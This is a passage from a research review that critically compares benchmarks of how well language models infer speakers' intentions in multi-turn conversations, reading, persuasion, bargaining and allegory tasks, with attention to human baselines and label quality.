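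A better test of seeking would remove the opponent and fix the difficulty in advance, as *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) does. The model questions a source that always answers truthfully, so its failures cannot be due to an evasive opponent. The researchers also know how many answers each problem requires. If the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle, asking about gills is enough to identify the shark, but telling all four apart takes three questions.

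### Whether the turns themselves cause misreading

In all these games, one participant withholds information. In another group of studies, the user reveals everything, but over several messages, so secrecy cannot explain any mistakes the models still make.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, cut instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one original problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know when he will have 60. In the divided version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then mentions his sister, how fast he makes snowballs, his target and the melting, one at a time.

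A small model, GPT-4o mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The model under test could reply in any way, and nobody told it that more details were coming. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces, so an early wrong answer could still be corrected later. To check the effect of the rewording, models also received all the pieces in a single message as a bulleted list.

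The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and mathematics. According to the paper's introduction, models averaged 90% with the complete instruction and 65% in conversation, a relative fall of about 28%. The abstract gives an average fall of 39%, presumably calculated differently. Every model did worse in conversation, even with only two turns.

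Over repeated runs of the same task, the models' best results were only slightly worse in conversation than with the complete instruction, but the gap between their best and worst results grew greatly. So the models were usually able to do the task when the instruction came in pieces, but they often failed to do it. Laban and Hayashi found that models answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own earlier answers even after the user had supplied the missing facts.

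By the final turn, the model had all the information it needed to infer the goal, so missing information can't explain its failure. The pattern is consistent with the model failing to combine evidence across turns, and in particular failing to revise an early guess.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* accepts these results but attributes them to misread intent. It argues that users express themselves in individual ways, while models assume an average user. To test this, the researchers placed a second model, a *mediator*, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. The mediator also has a short list of general rules, which another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with successful single requests. These comparisons used five instances from each kind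 of task.

The experiment used four of the original six kinds of task, with five runs of each item. The figures are average scores in percent:

| Assistant | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

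Newer and stronger models still had the problem. GPT-5.2 lost more points than GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek lost 34 points even though it writes out its reasoning before answering, which gave it a chance to combine the pieces of information. It lost about 15 to 20 points on mathematics and programming, but about 50 on database queries and on a task that involves calling software tools.

Forgetting doesn't seem to be the cause. GPT-4o mini's score rose only from 53.6 to 56.5 with a memory system that retrieves facts from earlier in the conversation, and to 54.7 with a summary.

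The rewriting works, but its success counts against part of the paper's theory. The paper argues that users leave out essential information, so no model could recover their intent from the conversation alone. But the mediator sees only the conversation and a set of general rules that add no facts about the task, so whatever it restored must have been possible to infer from what the user had already said. The result is therefore good evidence that the information was present and the assistant failed to use it.

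The rules suggest why. Under one rule, the mediator collects every number and detail that the user provided and ignores the assistant's replies. This discards the assistant's earlier guesses, which should help if Laban and Hayashi are right that models rely too much on them. Another rule does concern intent. It has the mediator assume that a user who hasn't explicitly approved an answer is not satisfied with it. The simulated user never objects to a wrong answer and just supplies the next detail, which an assistant could easily mistake for approval. In this respect the assistants may have had the wrong prior about how their user behaves, as the mismatch theory holds. Many real users would say that the answer was wrong, so the effect may be smaller outside the simulation.

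The two explanations are therefore more similar than the dispute suggests, and the experiment cannot separate them because the mediator addresses both. Comparing a mediator that only collects the user's statements with one that only has the rule about dissatisfaction would show how much each contributes.

### A question that needs no interpretation

Dialogue can lower a model's accuracy even when the user's final question is clear and all the facts are available. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, wrote 800 travel problems of eight types, such as working out the price of a group booking or the shortest walk between several sights. Each problem has two versions. One is a self-contained question with the data attached. In the other, the same question ends a conversation with a travel assistant that has already looked up the same data.

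Most of the eight models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the self-contained version. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored just over 0.70 because it often tried to write a program instead of answering. Both large and small models scored substantially lower in dialogue.

In one example, a traveller asks for the last train that reaches London before sunset, and the instructions give sunset as 7:57pm. The model chose the correct train when given the self-contained question. In the dialogue, it wrongly gave sunset as 9:20pm and recommended a train arriving at 9:27pm, which is too late even for a 9:20pm sunset.

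The model understood that the traveller wanted to arrive before sunset, so this error was not a misreading of intent. Kartáč and colleagues found that models in dialogue gave shorter replies and often stated an answer before working it out. One model quoted a total of £780 for a hotel stay and then listed rooms that came to £840.

The researchers changed one feature at a time to find the cause of the gap. The number of turns had the largest effect. Putting the traveller's requirements into a single message raised scores, and spreading the self-contained version over several turns lowered them. Removing the software tools from the prompt also helped many models. Telling models to act as a travel assistant made about half of them worse, even without a dialogue. Telling them to take more time over questions that need reasoning helped some models but left most of the gap.

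The study didn't use models that reason at length before replying, because the researchers considered them too slow and expensive for this kind of service. Such models should be less prone to answering first and calculating afterwards. DeepSeek's losses in the mediator experiment suggest that reasoning doesn't fully remove the effect of turns, although in that experiment the user's request was itself split into pieces.

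An assistant may therefore fail a user across several turns even though it understood what the user wanted. To measure misunderstanding, researchers need to ask the model what the user's goal is, as well as score the help it gives.

These effects also can't readily explain why Llama 3 70B did worse than people on ToMATO. In that test, the model receives a finished conversation in one message and took no part in it, so it has no earlier answers to stick to and no role to keep up. The mediator is in the same position, and it could usually work out what the user had asked for when the assistant in the conversation had failed to. On this evidence, models find it easier to read a finished conversation than to keep track of the other person's aims while taking part in one.

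## Tests on finished conversations between people

In other tests, a model reads a finished text it did not write and has to identify the intent behind it. None of these studies measured the models' writing on the same material, so they provide evidence only about solving.

Only two of the five main tests here use dialogues between people, since real speakers seldom record what they wanted. Two others use dialogues that models wrote, and the largest mixes many kinds of text.

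### Forty-nine collections in one test

Yin, Li and Carenini built the largest test, *IntentGrasp* (May 2026), from 49 existing collections in 12 domains. They adapted each collection's intent labels and converted every item to one multiple-choice format, with about eight options on average and sometimes more than one correct answer. The main set has 12,909 items.

Only 29% of these are dialogues. Another 44% are single queries, such as a customer's request to a bank, and the rest are monologues, including news reports. "Intent" is used broadly to include why a scientist cites a paper, why an author edits a sentence, and what a hateful post is meant to achieve. Only some of these resemble working out that Ruth wants Dan's car.

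The score for each item is F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of chosen options that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of correct options that the reader chose):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A reader who picks the one correct option and one wrong option scores 0.67. The table shows average scores, in percent, for seven of the 20 models.

| Reader | Main set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.7 | 21.5 |
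| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.3 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.7 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4 | 10.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.4 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.9 | 4.1 |
| Choosing one option at random | – | 15.2 |
| People (estimated) | 81.1 | 83.3 |

No model reached 60% on the main set. To save money, the researchers tested the nine proprietary models on three random samples of 470 items instead of the whole set. A model's score typically varied by about five points between samples, so the order of the leading models is uncertain.

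On the hard set of 470 items, 17 of the 20 models did worse than random guessing. The researchers built the set from items that the open models had failed, so the low scores of the 11 open models are largely a result of the selection. Llama 3.3 70B scored zero with the options in their original order. When the researchers shuffled the options, it scored between 5 and 6, still far below chance.

The other six models below chance are proprietary, and the selection affects them only indirectly. They scored worse than random guessing would, so they must have favoured particular wrong options, probably the same ones the open models chose. Either all these models misread the texts in the same way, or the official answer is often one that a sensible reader would not choose. Models may also have lost marks by choosing too many options, since all of them did worse on items with a single correct answer.

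Yin and colleagues estimated human performance from what the original collections had reported, mostly how often annotators agreed with each other, rather than by giving people the test. Twenty-nine of the 49 collections reported nothing usable, so the 81.1% estimate is based on about 40% of the items. Some of the reported figures are poor measures of accuracy. One collection counts as 100% because a single expert labelled it, so disagreement couldn't be measured. Others reported statistics that already subtract chance agreement, which would make the estimate too low.

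The estimate for the hard set is even weaker, because it assumes that people would do as well on the items that models failed as on the collections those items came from. Selecting items that models failed tends to pick out mislabelled and ambiguous ones, so people would probably score below 83.3% on the hard set, perhaps far below.

### Misreading speakers or misjudging labels

The training experiment in the same study helps explain the low scores. The researchers used a method they call Intentional Fine-Tuning to train two small models, Qwen3 4B and 8B, on 262,759 more examples from the same collections. The 4B model rose from 38.1% to 70.5% on the main set and from 3.6% to 32.5% on the hard set. The 8B model improved by similar amounts.

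After training, a model with four billion parameters beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 11 points. It probably did so by learning how each collection's annotators used their labels, such as which of two overlapping categories they preferred for a complaint that is also a request. It is unlikely to understand people better than Gemini does.

The researchers also repeated the training with one domain left out each time and tested the model on that domain. Each model gained about 6 points on average on the domains left out, compared with about 26 points per domain when the training data included all of them. If training had mainly taught the models to read intent, they should have kept most of the 26-point gain on domains they had not seen.

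| Domain (Qwen3 4B, main set) | Before training | Gain with the domain in training | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic response | 18.5 | 50.4 | 1.0 |
| Daily life | 50.3 | 37.5 | 4.9 |
| Writing | 23.9 | 30.5 | 0.6 |
| Teaching | 20.4 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| General | 53.6 | 33.4 | 24.2 |

Yin and colleagues describe this as strong generalisation across domains, but on average about three quarters of the gain depended on having seen examples from the domain itself. Every domain improved, and in the "general" one most of the gain remained without such examples. On the hard set, the two models averaged only about 12% on unseen domains, which is still below chance.

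On empathetic response, a model trained on the other 11 domains gained one point, while a model also trained on this domain's labels gained 50. Practising on a domain such as policy documents might teach a model specialist knowledge, but that explains the gain less well here, because empathetic response consists of everyday conversation about feelings.

Labelling errors may also contribute. *Contextual Semantic Parsing for Multilingual Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2021) reports faulty annotations in 26% of 200 manually checked turns from MultiWOZ, a widely used collection of conversations about bookings. *MultiWOZ 2.3* (2020) corrects many of the collection's inconsistencies, which it attributes to annotators interpreting the same material differently. IntentGrasp takes nearly 1,000 items from two later versions of MultiWOZ. However, many of the known errors concern details such as the value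 of a booking field rather than what the user wanted. The hard set includes no MultiWOZ items, so these errors cannot explain its scores.

*Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) found that correcting systematic label errors substantially raised models' scores on several popular tests. It argues that when more than a fifth of the labels are wrong, the cause is probably the instructions given to annotators rather than their carelessness.

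The IntentGrasp labels cannot be mostly noise, because the trained 4B model scored 88% on daily life, and no amount of training would let it predict random labels. The labels seem regular enough to learn but hard for a newcomer to guess, so much of the models' shortfall is probably due to unfamiliarity with them. The study can't show how much is due to misreading intent, but giving the same items to people who have never seen the annotators' instructions would. If those people also scored around 60%, there would be little evidence that models read intent worse than people do.

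### The overall goal and the purpose of one turn

ToMATO's questions are about a character's state of mind at one moment. A reader can answer one wrongly while knowing the speaker's overall goal, or answer it correctly without knowing that goal. For example, a reader could see that Ruth asked about the repair to check the car's condition but not realise that she wanted to drive it.

In *PersuasiveToM*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested both levels on 525 dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another to do something. In their main example, Bob wants Alice to come on a tour of a botanical garden, but Alice would rather go shopping. A language model wrote the dialogues for an earlier collection.

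To identify the overall goal, the reader answers a yes-or-no question about whether the persuader favours the stated outcome. For a single turn, it chooses the purpose from six options, which the researchers derived from a psychologist's six principles of persuasion. The options include making something seem rare, pointing to what other people do, and offering a concession or benefit.

| What the reader must identify | Chance | Best model | People |
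|---|---|---|---|
| What the persuader wants overall | 50.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| The purpose of the persuader's turn | 16.7 | 46.1 | 78.0 |
| Whether the other person is coming round | 33.3 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| The intention in the other person's turn | 25.0 | 88.8 | 94.5 |

The contrast between the first two rows remains after correcting for the number of options. The best model's corrected score is 97.5% for the overall goal and 35% for the purpose of a turn. People's corrected score for the purpose of a turn is 74%.

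But the question about the overall goal requires almost no inference. The prompt tells the model that one speaker is trying to persuade the other to do something, and the question itself says what that is. A near-perfect score on this question therefore isn't evidence that a model could infer a goal it hadn't been told.

The low scores for single turns are also doubtful evidence that the models read dialogue poorly. All eight models, from ones with about seven billion parameters to GPT-4o, scored between 39% and 46%, with or without step-by-step reasoning. On questions about what the persuader believes, their scores ranged from 66% to 89%. If the single-turn questions measured reading skill, GPT-4o should have scored clearly higher than the others on them too.

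Most of the models tended to choose the option about concessions, promises or benefits. In one dialogue, Bob tries to interest someone who loves Paris in a trip to Bali by listing white-water rafting, volcanoes and hidden waterfalls. GPT-4o answered that he was offering benefits, while the official answer is that he was making the trip seem unique or scarce. Both answers seem reasonable, since nearly every argument for a holiday mentions some benefit. Yu and colleagues suspect that training for safety and politeness causes the tendency, but the breadth of the option could explain much of it.

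Still, the majority vote of three graduate students matched the official answer on 78% of 50 dialogues, so the categories are usable. DeepSeek-V3 assigned most of the official labels, using 25 dialogues labelled by three graduate students as a guide, and a check on 100 dialogues found good agreement. If the same students did both tasks, practice with the labels would have helped them. The 32-point gap probably reflects some misreading as well as the kind of unfamiliarity that IntentGrasp seems to involve.

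Questions about the persuaded person's wishes may be a better test, because those wishes change during the conversation. Models made most of their mistakes in the middle, when the person was wavering. GPT-4o answered all of these questions correctly in only 19% of dialogues, compared with 61% for people. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy on individual questions from 50% to 69%, but lowered the share of dialogues it got entirely right to 7%. These models date from 2024, so current ones may track these changes much better.

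### A buyer's intent, turn by turn

Wang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents*, scored every turn of a negotiation. Their study comes the closest of these to running a round trip. They had a model extract a hierarchy of intents from 10,000 real conversations on a second-hand marketplace, with 65 intents at the most detailed level. They then picked a product and a sequence of intents, and a language model wrote the buyer's lines to match. The model under test read the product details and the conversation up to each turn, then picked the buyer's intent from 20 candidates.

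An appendix to the study gives "the asymmetry between authoring and solving" as the reason for this design. Work on dialogue has therefore used this wording before, though only in passing and not as a defined measure.

Qwen2.5 72B had the best F1 score in this September 2025 test, 55.0% on three-turn conversations. GPT-5 reached 52.0% on the same conversations. Scores were slightly lower with two turns and with four or more, so adding turns didn't consistently raise or lower scores. DeepSeek-V3 scored below 27% throughout, but more than half of its answers failed to follow the format because they weren't among the candidates.

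These results do not establish the asymmetry, because they include no human readers and no score for the writing. A Qwen model extracted the intents, and if one also wrote the buyer's lines, Qwen readers may have had an advantage.

The results for individual intents give more reason for doubt. Models did best, at 83% to 87%, on clear requests such as asking whether a product is genuine or what a term means. They were right only 18% of the time on greetings, 16% on an intent called "IgnoreInappropriateRequest" and 4% on "PromoteLogisticsService". GPT-5 can probably recognise a greeting. The other two names sound like things a seller's assistant should do rather than things a buyer wants, so a model that correctly understood the buyer could easily fail to choose them.

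### Real conversations with near-perfect scores

Models did extremely well on the conversations between real people in *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, April 2026). The conversations come from counselling sessions, emotional support chats and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. A model reads a few turns and chooses among four descriptions of what a speaker believes, wants, intends, feels, knows or trusts. On questions about intentions, Qwen3 235B scored 99.4%, Gemini 3 Pro 98.0% and GPT-5 96.1%.

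The answer options probably explain part of why real counselling is so much easier to interpret than an invented holiday pitch. For the counselling test, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong descriptions, and people then removed items without a clear answer. The right answers are therefore GPT-4o's interpretations that people accepted, and the wrong ones may have been easy to dismiss. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that traces of GPT-4o's style may remain. In PersuasiveToM, by contrast, several of the six fixed purposes may fit the same turn.

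The human baseline is not a useful comparison, because crowd workers scored between 24% and 32% across the three sources and guessing would score about 25%. The researchers attribute the low scores to long, specialised dialogues and lapses in concentration. But the professional checkers agreed closely about which answers were right, so it is much more plausible that the crowd workers hardly engaged with the task than that ordinary people understand conversation no better than chance.

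Another part of the test reverses the direction. The model receives only a description of a speaker's state of mind, without the conversation, and picks the continuation that fits it. GPT-5 scored 15% to 17%, again below chance, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% to 87%. A professional counsellor answered all 20 questions in a sample correctly. Like authoring, the task runs from intent to dialogue, although the model picks a continuation rather than writing one. This direction was harder for most models, the opposite of what the asymmetry would suggest. However, the wrong continuations were deliberately close to the right one, and GPT-5 did far better when the wrong ones came from unrelated conversations.

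### Keeping a record of a team's goals

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, dropped the answer options. They used six recorded conversations, totalling 1,142 utterances, between pairs of people on a search task. A searcher walks through a building looking for coloured boxes, while a director guides them from a map that contains errors. After every utterance, the reader writes down any change in what each person believes, is committed to and is trying to achieve, including what each thinks the other believes.

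Three models kept such a record from the words alone: o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and a small version of Gemma. So did two people, who first worked separately and then settled their differences. Two people with access to video made the reference record. A language model compared each record with the reference and counted four kinds of discrepancy. Added up over the six conversations, the counts were:

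| Discrepancy | o3-mini | Gemma | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the reference | 181 | 813 | 931 | 958 |
| Leaves something out | 394 | 1 | 930 | 383 |
| Adds something unsupported | 645 | 446 | 1,510 | 233 |
| States something false | 18 | 5 | 25 | 3 |
| Total | 1,238 | 1,265 | 3,396 | 1,577 |
| Counted discrepancies that were real, first conversation | 88% | 79% | 73% | 52% |

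Gemma and o3-mini did better than people on the totals, but people added far fewer unsupported claims than any model. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz emphasise this difference.

The last row gives reason to doubt the totals. Each model judged its own record, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the people's. When the researchers checked the first conversation by hand, nearly half of the errors that Sonnet had attributed to people were not errors. If the same proportions held throughout, people would have the fewest real discrepancies, at about 830, compared with about 1,000 for Gemma, 1,080 for o3-mini and 2,460 for Sonnet. This correction is rough because it relies on one conversation and ignores errors that the judges missed.

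The fairest comparison is between people and Sonnet, because the same judge assessed both sets of records. Sonnet's records had more than twice as many discrepancies as people's, even before any correction. Some of this difference may be due to length, since a longer record has more chances to differ from the reference.

In one case, the director mentions a cubicle on the searcher's right and asks whether there is a door straight ahead. O3-mini gave the director's goal as confirming features of the surroundings in order to navigate accurately. The judge marked this as unsupported because the reference had no new goal at that point. But it is a very natural reading of the question, and arguably correct. The human annotators may have thought the goal too obvious to write down.

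The study also doesn't report goals separately from beliefs, and many of the entries concern where someone is standing. It is modest evidence that people infer less from little information than these models did, and weaker evidence about how well either group infers intent.

Video can show where the searcher was, but the only direct way to find out what the searcher wanted is to ask. *AttuneBench* (2026) uses participants' own annotations of emotions and preferences as the correct answers. GPT-5.5, the best model at naming emotions, had an F1 score of only 0.14 over 200 conversations. Three outside readers also scored low, between 0.17 and 0.19, on seven of those conversations.

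### The scores side by side

The studies differ too much in format for their scores to be ranked. The number of options, for example, ranges from two to 20.

| Study and date | Source of the text | What the reader infers | Answer format | Human baseline | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, main set, May 2026 | 49 collections, 29% dialogue | Intent of a query, dialogue or monologue | 2 to 10 options, one or more correct | 81.1%, estimated | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59.7%; Qwen3 4B after training, 70.5% |
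| Yin and colleagues, hard set, May 2026 | Items that open models failed | The same | 3 to 10 options, nearly always one correct | 83.3%, estimated | Gemini 3 Flash, 24.7%; Qwen3 4B after training, 32.5% |
| Yu and colleagues, overall goal, 2025 | Persuasion, written by a model | Whether the persuader wants a stated outcome | Yes or no | 100% | GPT-4o, 98.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, single turn, 2025 | The same | Purpose of the persuader's turn | 6 options | 78.0% | GPT-4o, 46.1% |
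| Wang and colleagues, September 2025 | Bargaining, buyer's lines written by a model | Buyer's intent at each turn | 20 options | None | Qwen2.5 72B, 55.0% |
| Yadav and colleagues, April 2026 | Counselling, support and persuasion between people | A speaker's intention | 4 options | Near chance on all question types | Qwen3 235B, 99.4% |
| Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026 | Search task between people | Beliefs, commitments and goals | Written record | 1,577 discrepancies | o3-mini, 1,238 discrepancies |

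The strongest human comparison in the table, 78% against 46% for single turns of persuasion, comes from invented dialogues and 2024 models. In the tests that use real conversations, one human baseline is at chance and the other depends on a judge that was wrong about half the time. The tests therefore give little support to the general claim that current models read other people's intentions worse than people do. They better support the narrower claim that models do poorly when they must sort a remark into someone else's categories without having seen how those are used.

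No IntentGrasp scores are known for the models of late 2026. The nearest recent results come from theory-of-mind tests. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (October 2026) reports scores of 59.4% for GPT-6 Sol and 59.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 on questions about what one person believes about another's state of mind. A prompting method designed for such questions raised both scores to about 71%. The questions don't require a model to identify a speaker's goal.

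*Jev-ToM* (2026), also from October, comes closer, with 1,309 questions about goals, desires and intentions from several existing tests. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 76.2% of them correctly, and a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 74.4%. The newer model is much better at most other tasks, so these older questions probably no longer measure the difference between the two, though reading intent could be an exception to the general improvement.

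## Studies in which models read better than they write, and comparisons from mathematics

Some studies have found that models judge or interpret text better than they write it, which looks like the reverse of the authoring-solving asymmetry. But in most of these studies, the reader has help that a solver reading Ruth's conversation would not have, such as being told what to look for or being given a short list of possible answers.

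### Speakers and listeners

In April 2026, Sieker and Zarrieß tested 14 models on the same items in two roles, as a *speaker* that produces a reply or a word and as a *listener* that judges one.

In the first task, a prompt contains a false assumption, as the question about the king of France does, and a good speaker challenges it instead of accepting it. The prompts are in German and concern politically sensitive subjects. In the second task, the speaker fills a gap in a short story with one of two words, such as "the" or "a". For example, people say "the sun" rather than "a sun" because there is only one. In the third task, which tests logic, the speaker completes a conclusion with the name of a colour, and the listener says whether a finished conclusion follows from the premises.

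The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent. Only three models took the false-assumption task, which reused replies that people had labelled for two earlier studies.

| Task | Model | As speaker | As listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assumptions, first set | Mistral 7B | 2 | 33 |
| False assumptions, first set | GPT-4o | 84 | 78 |
| False assumptions, second set | GPT-4o | 38 | 63 |
| Choosing a word | Qwen3 14B | 42 | 98 |
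| Choosing a word | GPT-4o | 67 | 92 |
| Choosing a word | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 82 |
| Choosing a word | GPT-5 | 100 | 86 |
| Logic | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 51 |
| Logic | GPT-4.1 | 69 | 41 |
| Logic | GPT-5 | 100 | 100 |

Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that many models are substantially better listeners than speakers, but in two of the tasks guessing helps listeners more than speakers. In the false-assumption task, the listener chooses among three labels, so Mistral's 33% matches chance. In the logic task, the listener answers true or false, and no model except GPT-5 scored above 56%. Llama's 48-point advantage as a listener is therefore weak evidence that it can judge an argument.

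The word task is a fairer comparison because both roles choose between two options. Ten of the 14 models did better as listeners, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better as speakers. When the story called for "the", many models wrote "a" at least half the time as speakers but nearly always recognised the mistake as listeners. When it called for "a", many speakers were almost perfect, and the listeners' advantage largely disappeared. The weaker models seem to default to writing "a" even though they can recognise the distinction. A few of the figures are unreliable. For example, Olmo 2 13B had the largest gap, 71 points, but the researchers could interpret only 38% of its answers as a speaker.

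They also asked whether a model that judges an item correctly is more likely to produce the right answer on that item. Their measure is

Δ = P(speaker right | listener right) − P(speaker right | listener wrong)

On the second set of false assumptions, GPT-4o challenged the assumption in 60.9% of the items it had judged correctly and 4.9% of those it had misjudged, so Δ was 56 points. For Llama, Δ was −17 points. In the word task, Δ was zero or negative for all 12 models for which the researchers could calculate it. GPT-4o chose the right word in 64% of the items it had judged correctly and in all the items it had misjudged.

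Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that recognising an error may even interfere with producing the right word. A simpler explanation is that pooling the two kinds of item would make Δ negative without any interference if speakers mostly fail on "the" and listeners mostly fail on "a". GPT-4o also misjudged only about 8% of the items, so one side of its comparison contains few items.

The large positive values also need careful interpretation. The design suggests that each model judged its own replies. If so, the figures for the first set imply that GPT-4o correctly labelled nearly all of its replies that challenged the assumption, but only about one in ten of those that did not. It would then usually miss its own failures to challenge the assumption, which are the cases where a judge is useful, despite its 78% accuracy and a Δ of 94 points.

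These results are compatible with the authoring-solving asymmetry, because in both cases the side that has been told more does better. In the false-assumption task, the listener is given the assumption in writing, along with guidelines for labelling the reply, while the speaker gets only the original prompt and has to notice the problem. In Ruth's conversation, the author knows the goal and the solver has to find it. The study has no human participants, so it can't show whether the models listen less well than their speaking would suggest.

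*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes more generally that accurate evaluation takes much less capacity than generation, because a writer has to plan a whole text while an evaluator only looks for inconsistencies and content errors. This explanation is plausible for a reply about the king of France, but it applies less well to Ruth's conversation, which contains no error to find.

### Clues that give too much away

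In the picture game that Ahuja and colleagues adapted from *Dixit*, a good clue is one that only some of the players understand. For each of the seven models, all the other players guessed the picture for 52% to 76% of clues. Clues that nobody understood made up at most 8%. For a picture of a many-headed dragon, GPT-5 offered "Too many heads of department", a pun that makes the picture obvious. The best storyteller earned about 4.3 points per game out of a possible 11.

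The models could give subtler clues when they shared knowledge that their opponents lacked. In one version, two players had read the same ten short stories and knew this about each other, while their two opponents had not read them. The strongest reasoning models gave 30% to 50% fewer obvious clues in this version. When the models were not told that another player knew the stories, they rarely inferred it from the clues. The researchers found signs of this inference in only 5% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10% for GPT-5, although they could examine only the models' written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

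The hardest writing task is set in an invented dictatorship. An author has up to ten chances to write a story about a banned subject, such as democracy. A critic who has read the author's earlier stories must recognise the subject, while a state inquisitor who knows the author's reputation must mistake the story for praise of the regime. Gemini 2.5 Pro plays both the critic and the inquisitor. GPT-5 was the best author, averaging 2.2 successes in ten, but it never succeeded when the inquisitor believed the author was disloyal.

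Even 2.2 may be too high. GPT-5's successes all came from texts that weren't really stories, such as neutral official manuals, which the critic interpreted as satire. A control author told to write only praise also "succeeded" 0.4 times in ten, so the critic sometimes found dissent that nobody had put there.

Ahuja and colleagues had no human players, and a clue that is obvious to three language models may not be obvious to people. The earlier test with a guessing game found that a model's clues suited a model reader better than they suited people. Still, other work also suggests that models state goals too openly. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026), models played chatbot users, each with a task. GPT-5.6 Sol conveyed its task accurately, in polished and exhaustive messages. The researchers ran three detectors of machine-written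 text over each conversation, and only 10% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conversations passed as human on at least one detector. A much smaller model that they trained specifically to imitate users reached 72%.

This openness makes the reader's job easier. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones and found that the simulated ones volunteered all the relevant information at the start. The AI agents serving them succeeded in up to 77.8% of cases, compared with 63.6% with real people. Simulated customers were also more patient with the agents' mistakes, so openness explains only part of the 14-point difference. But a model that reads model-written dialogues well may do worse with a person like Ruth, and a reading test built from model-written dialogues will tend to hide part of any asymmetry.

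### Allegories, and a writer that missed its own meaning

Ahuja and colleagues also tested reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 270 fantasy and science-fiction stories, each representing one of 27 historical events. In the story representing the Great Depression, a planet called Xylos runs out of energy and shuts off its trade with other worlds. Other models then read the stories under several conditions. The table shows the percentage of stories for which each model named the right event.

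| Reader | Asked for a critic's analysis | Asked whether the story alludes to a historical event | The same question, with an author's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5 | 93.0 | 95.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.8 | 65.2 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 63.0 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1 | 48.9 | 53.0 |

Asking about a historical event accounts for 37 of the 47 points by which Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 26% to 73%, its best result. The rest came from giving the reader a name that fits the event's culture, such as an Indian name for an event in India. Naming the author this way helped almost as much. The 26% is hardly evidence of poor reading, since a critic can analyse a story well without saying which event it resembles.

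The last row is the most relevant to authoring and solving. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote these stories but named the event in only 49% of them, even when asked directly. GPT-5 found the event in 93%, so most of the stories did convey it. This is close to a round trip, and it suggests the asymmetry exists in at least one model. GPT-5 showed no such gap, recognising the event in 96% of the 54 stories it wrote itself.

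Flash's difficulty may come more from recalling the history than from inferring the intent. It had an encyclopedia article about the event when it wrote an allegory, but had to recall the event from memory when it read one. The study included no human readers or writers, so it doesn't show whether people who write allegories this well would read them better.

### The question behind a text

Creanga and Dinu (2026) reported in *Reading Between the Lines* that models were better than people at identifying why someone wrote a text. They had 55 students write 335 short texts by hand in a classroom, so that no language model could help them. For each text, the student thought of a question, wrote an answer to it, and then made up two other questions that could plausibly have prompted the same text.

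One student began with "Why do people get upset?" and wrote about harsh words, missed promises and the feeling of being ignored. The two decoy questions were about why it is hard to stay calm when things go wrong and how small misunderstandings turn into big conflicts. All three questions fit the text fairly well.

Readers first guessed the question unaided, and then chose it from the three.

| Reader | Similarity of unaided guess to the true question | Score for choosing among three |
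|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| People | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Simple word-count classifier | – | 0.35 |

A program computes the similarity scores by comparing the meanings of sentences. The students' own decoys scored about 0.61 and 0.58 against the true questions, so people's unaided guesses were only a little closer to the true questions than deliberately wrong answers were. Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses were clearly closer.

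This test avoids several problems with the tests on finished conversations. The writers recorded their aim before they wrote, nobody selected the texts because models had failed on them, and the human score comes from individual readers rather than a majority vote. The classifier's near-random score also suggests that the answer can't be inferred from word choice alone.

It is weaker evidence about the best human readers. The annotators were student volunteers whose first language was not English, and they agreed with one another only modestly, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some may not have tried hard. The true question may also differ from the decoys in a way a careful reader can learn to spot. In the example, the true question is the broadest of the three, as one might expect of a question someone chose before having anything to say about it.

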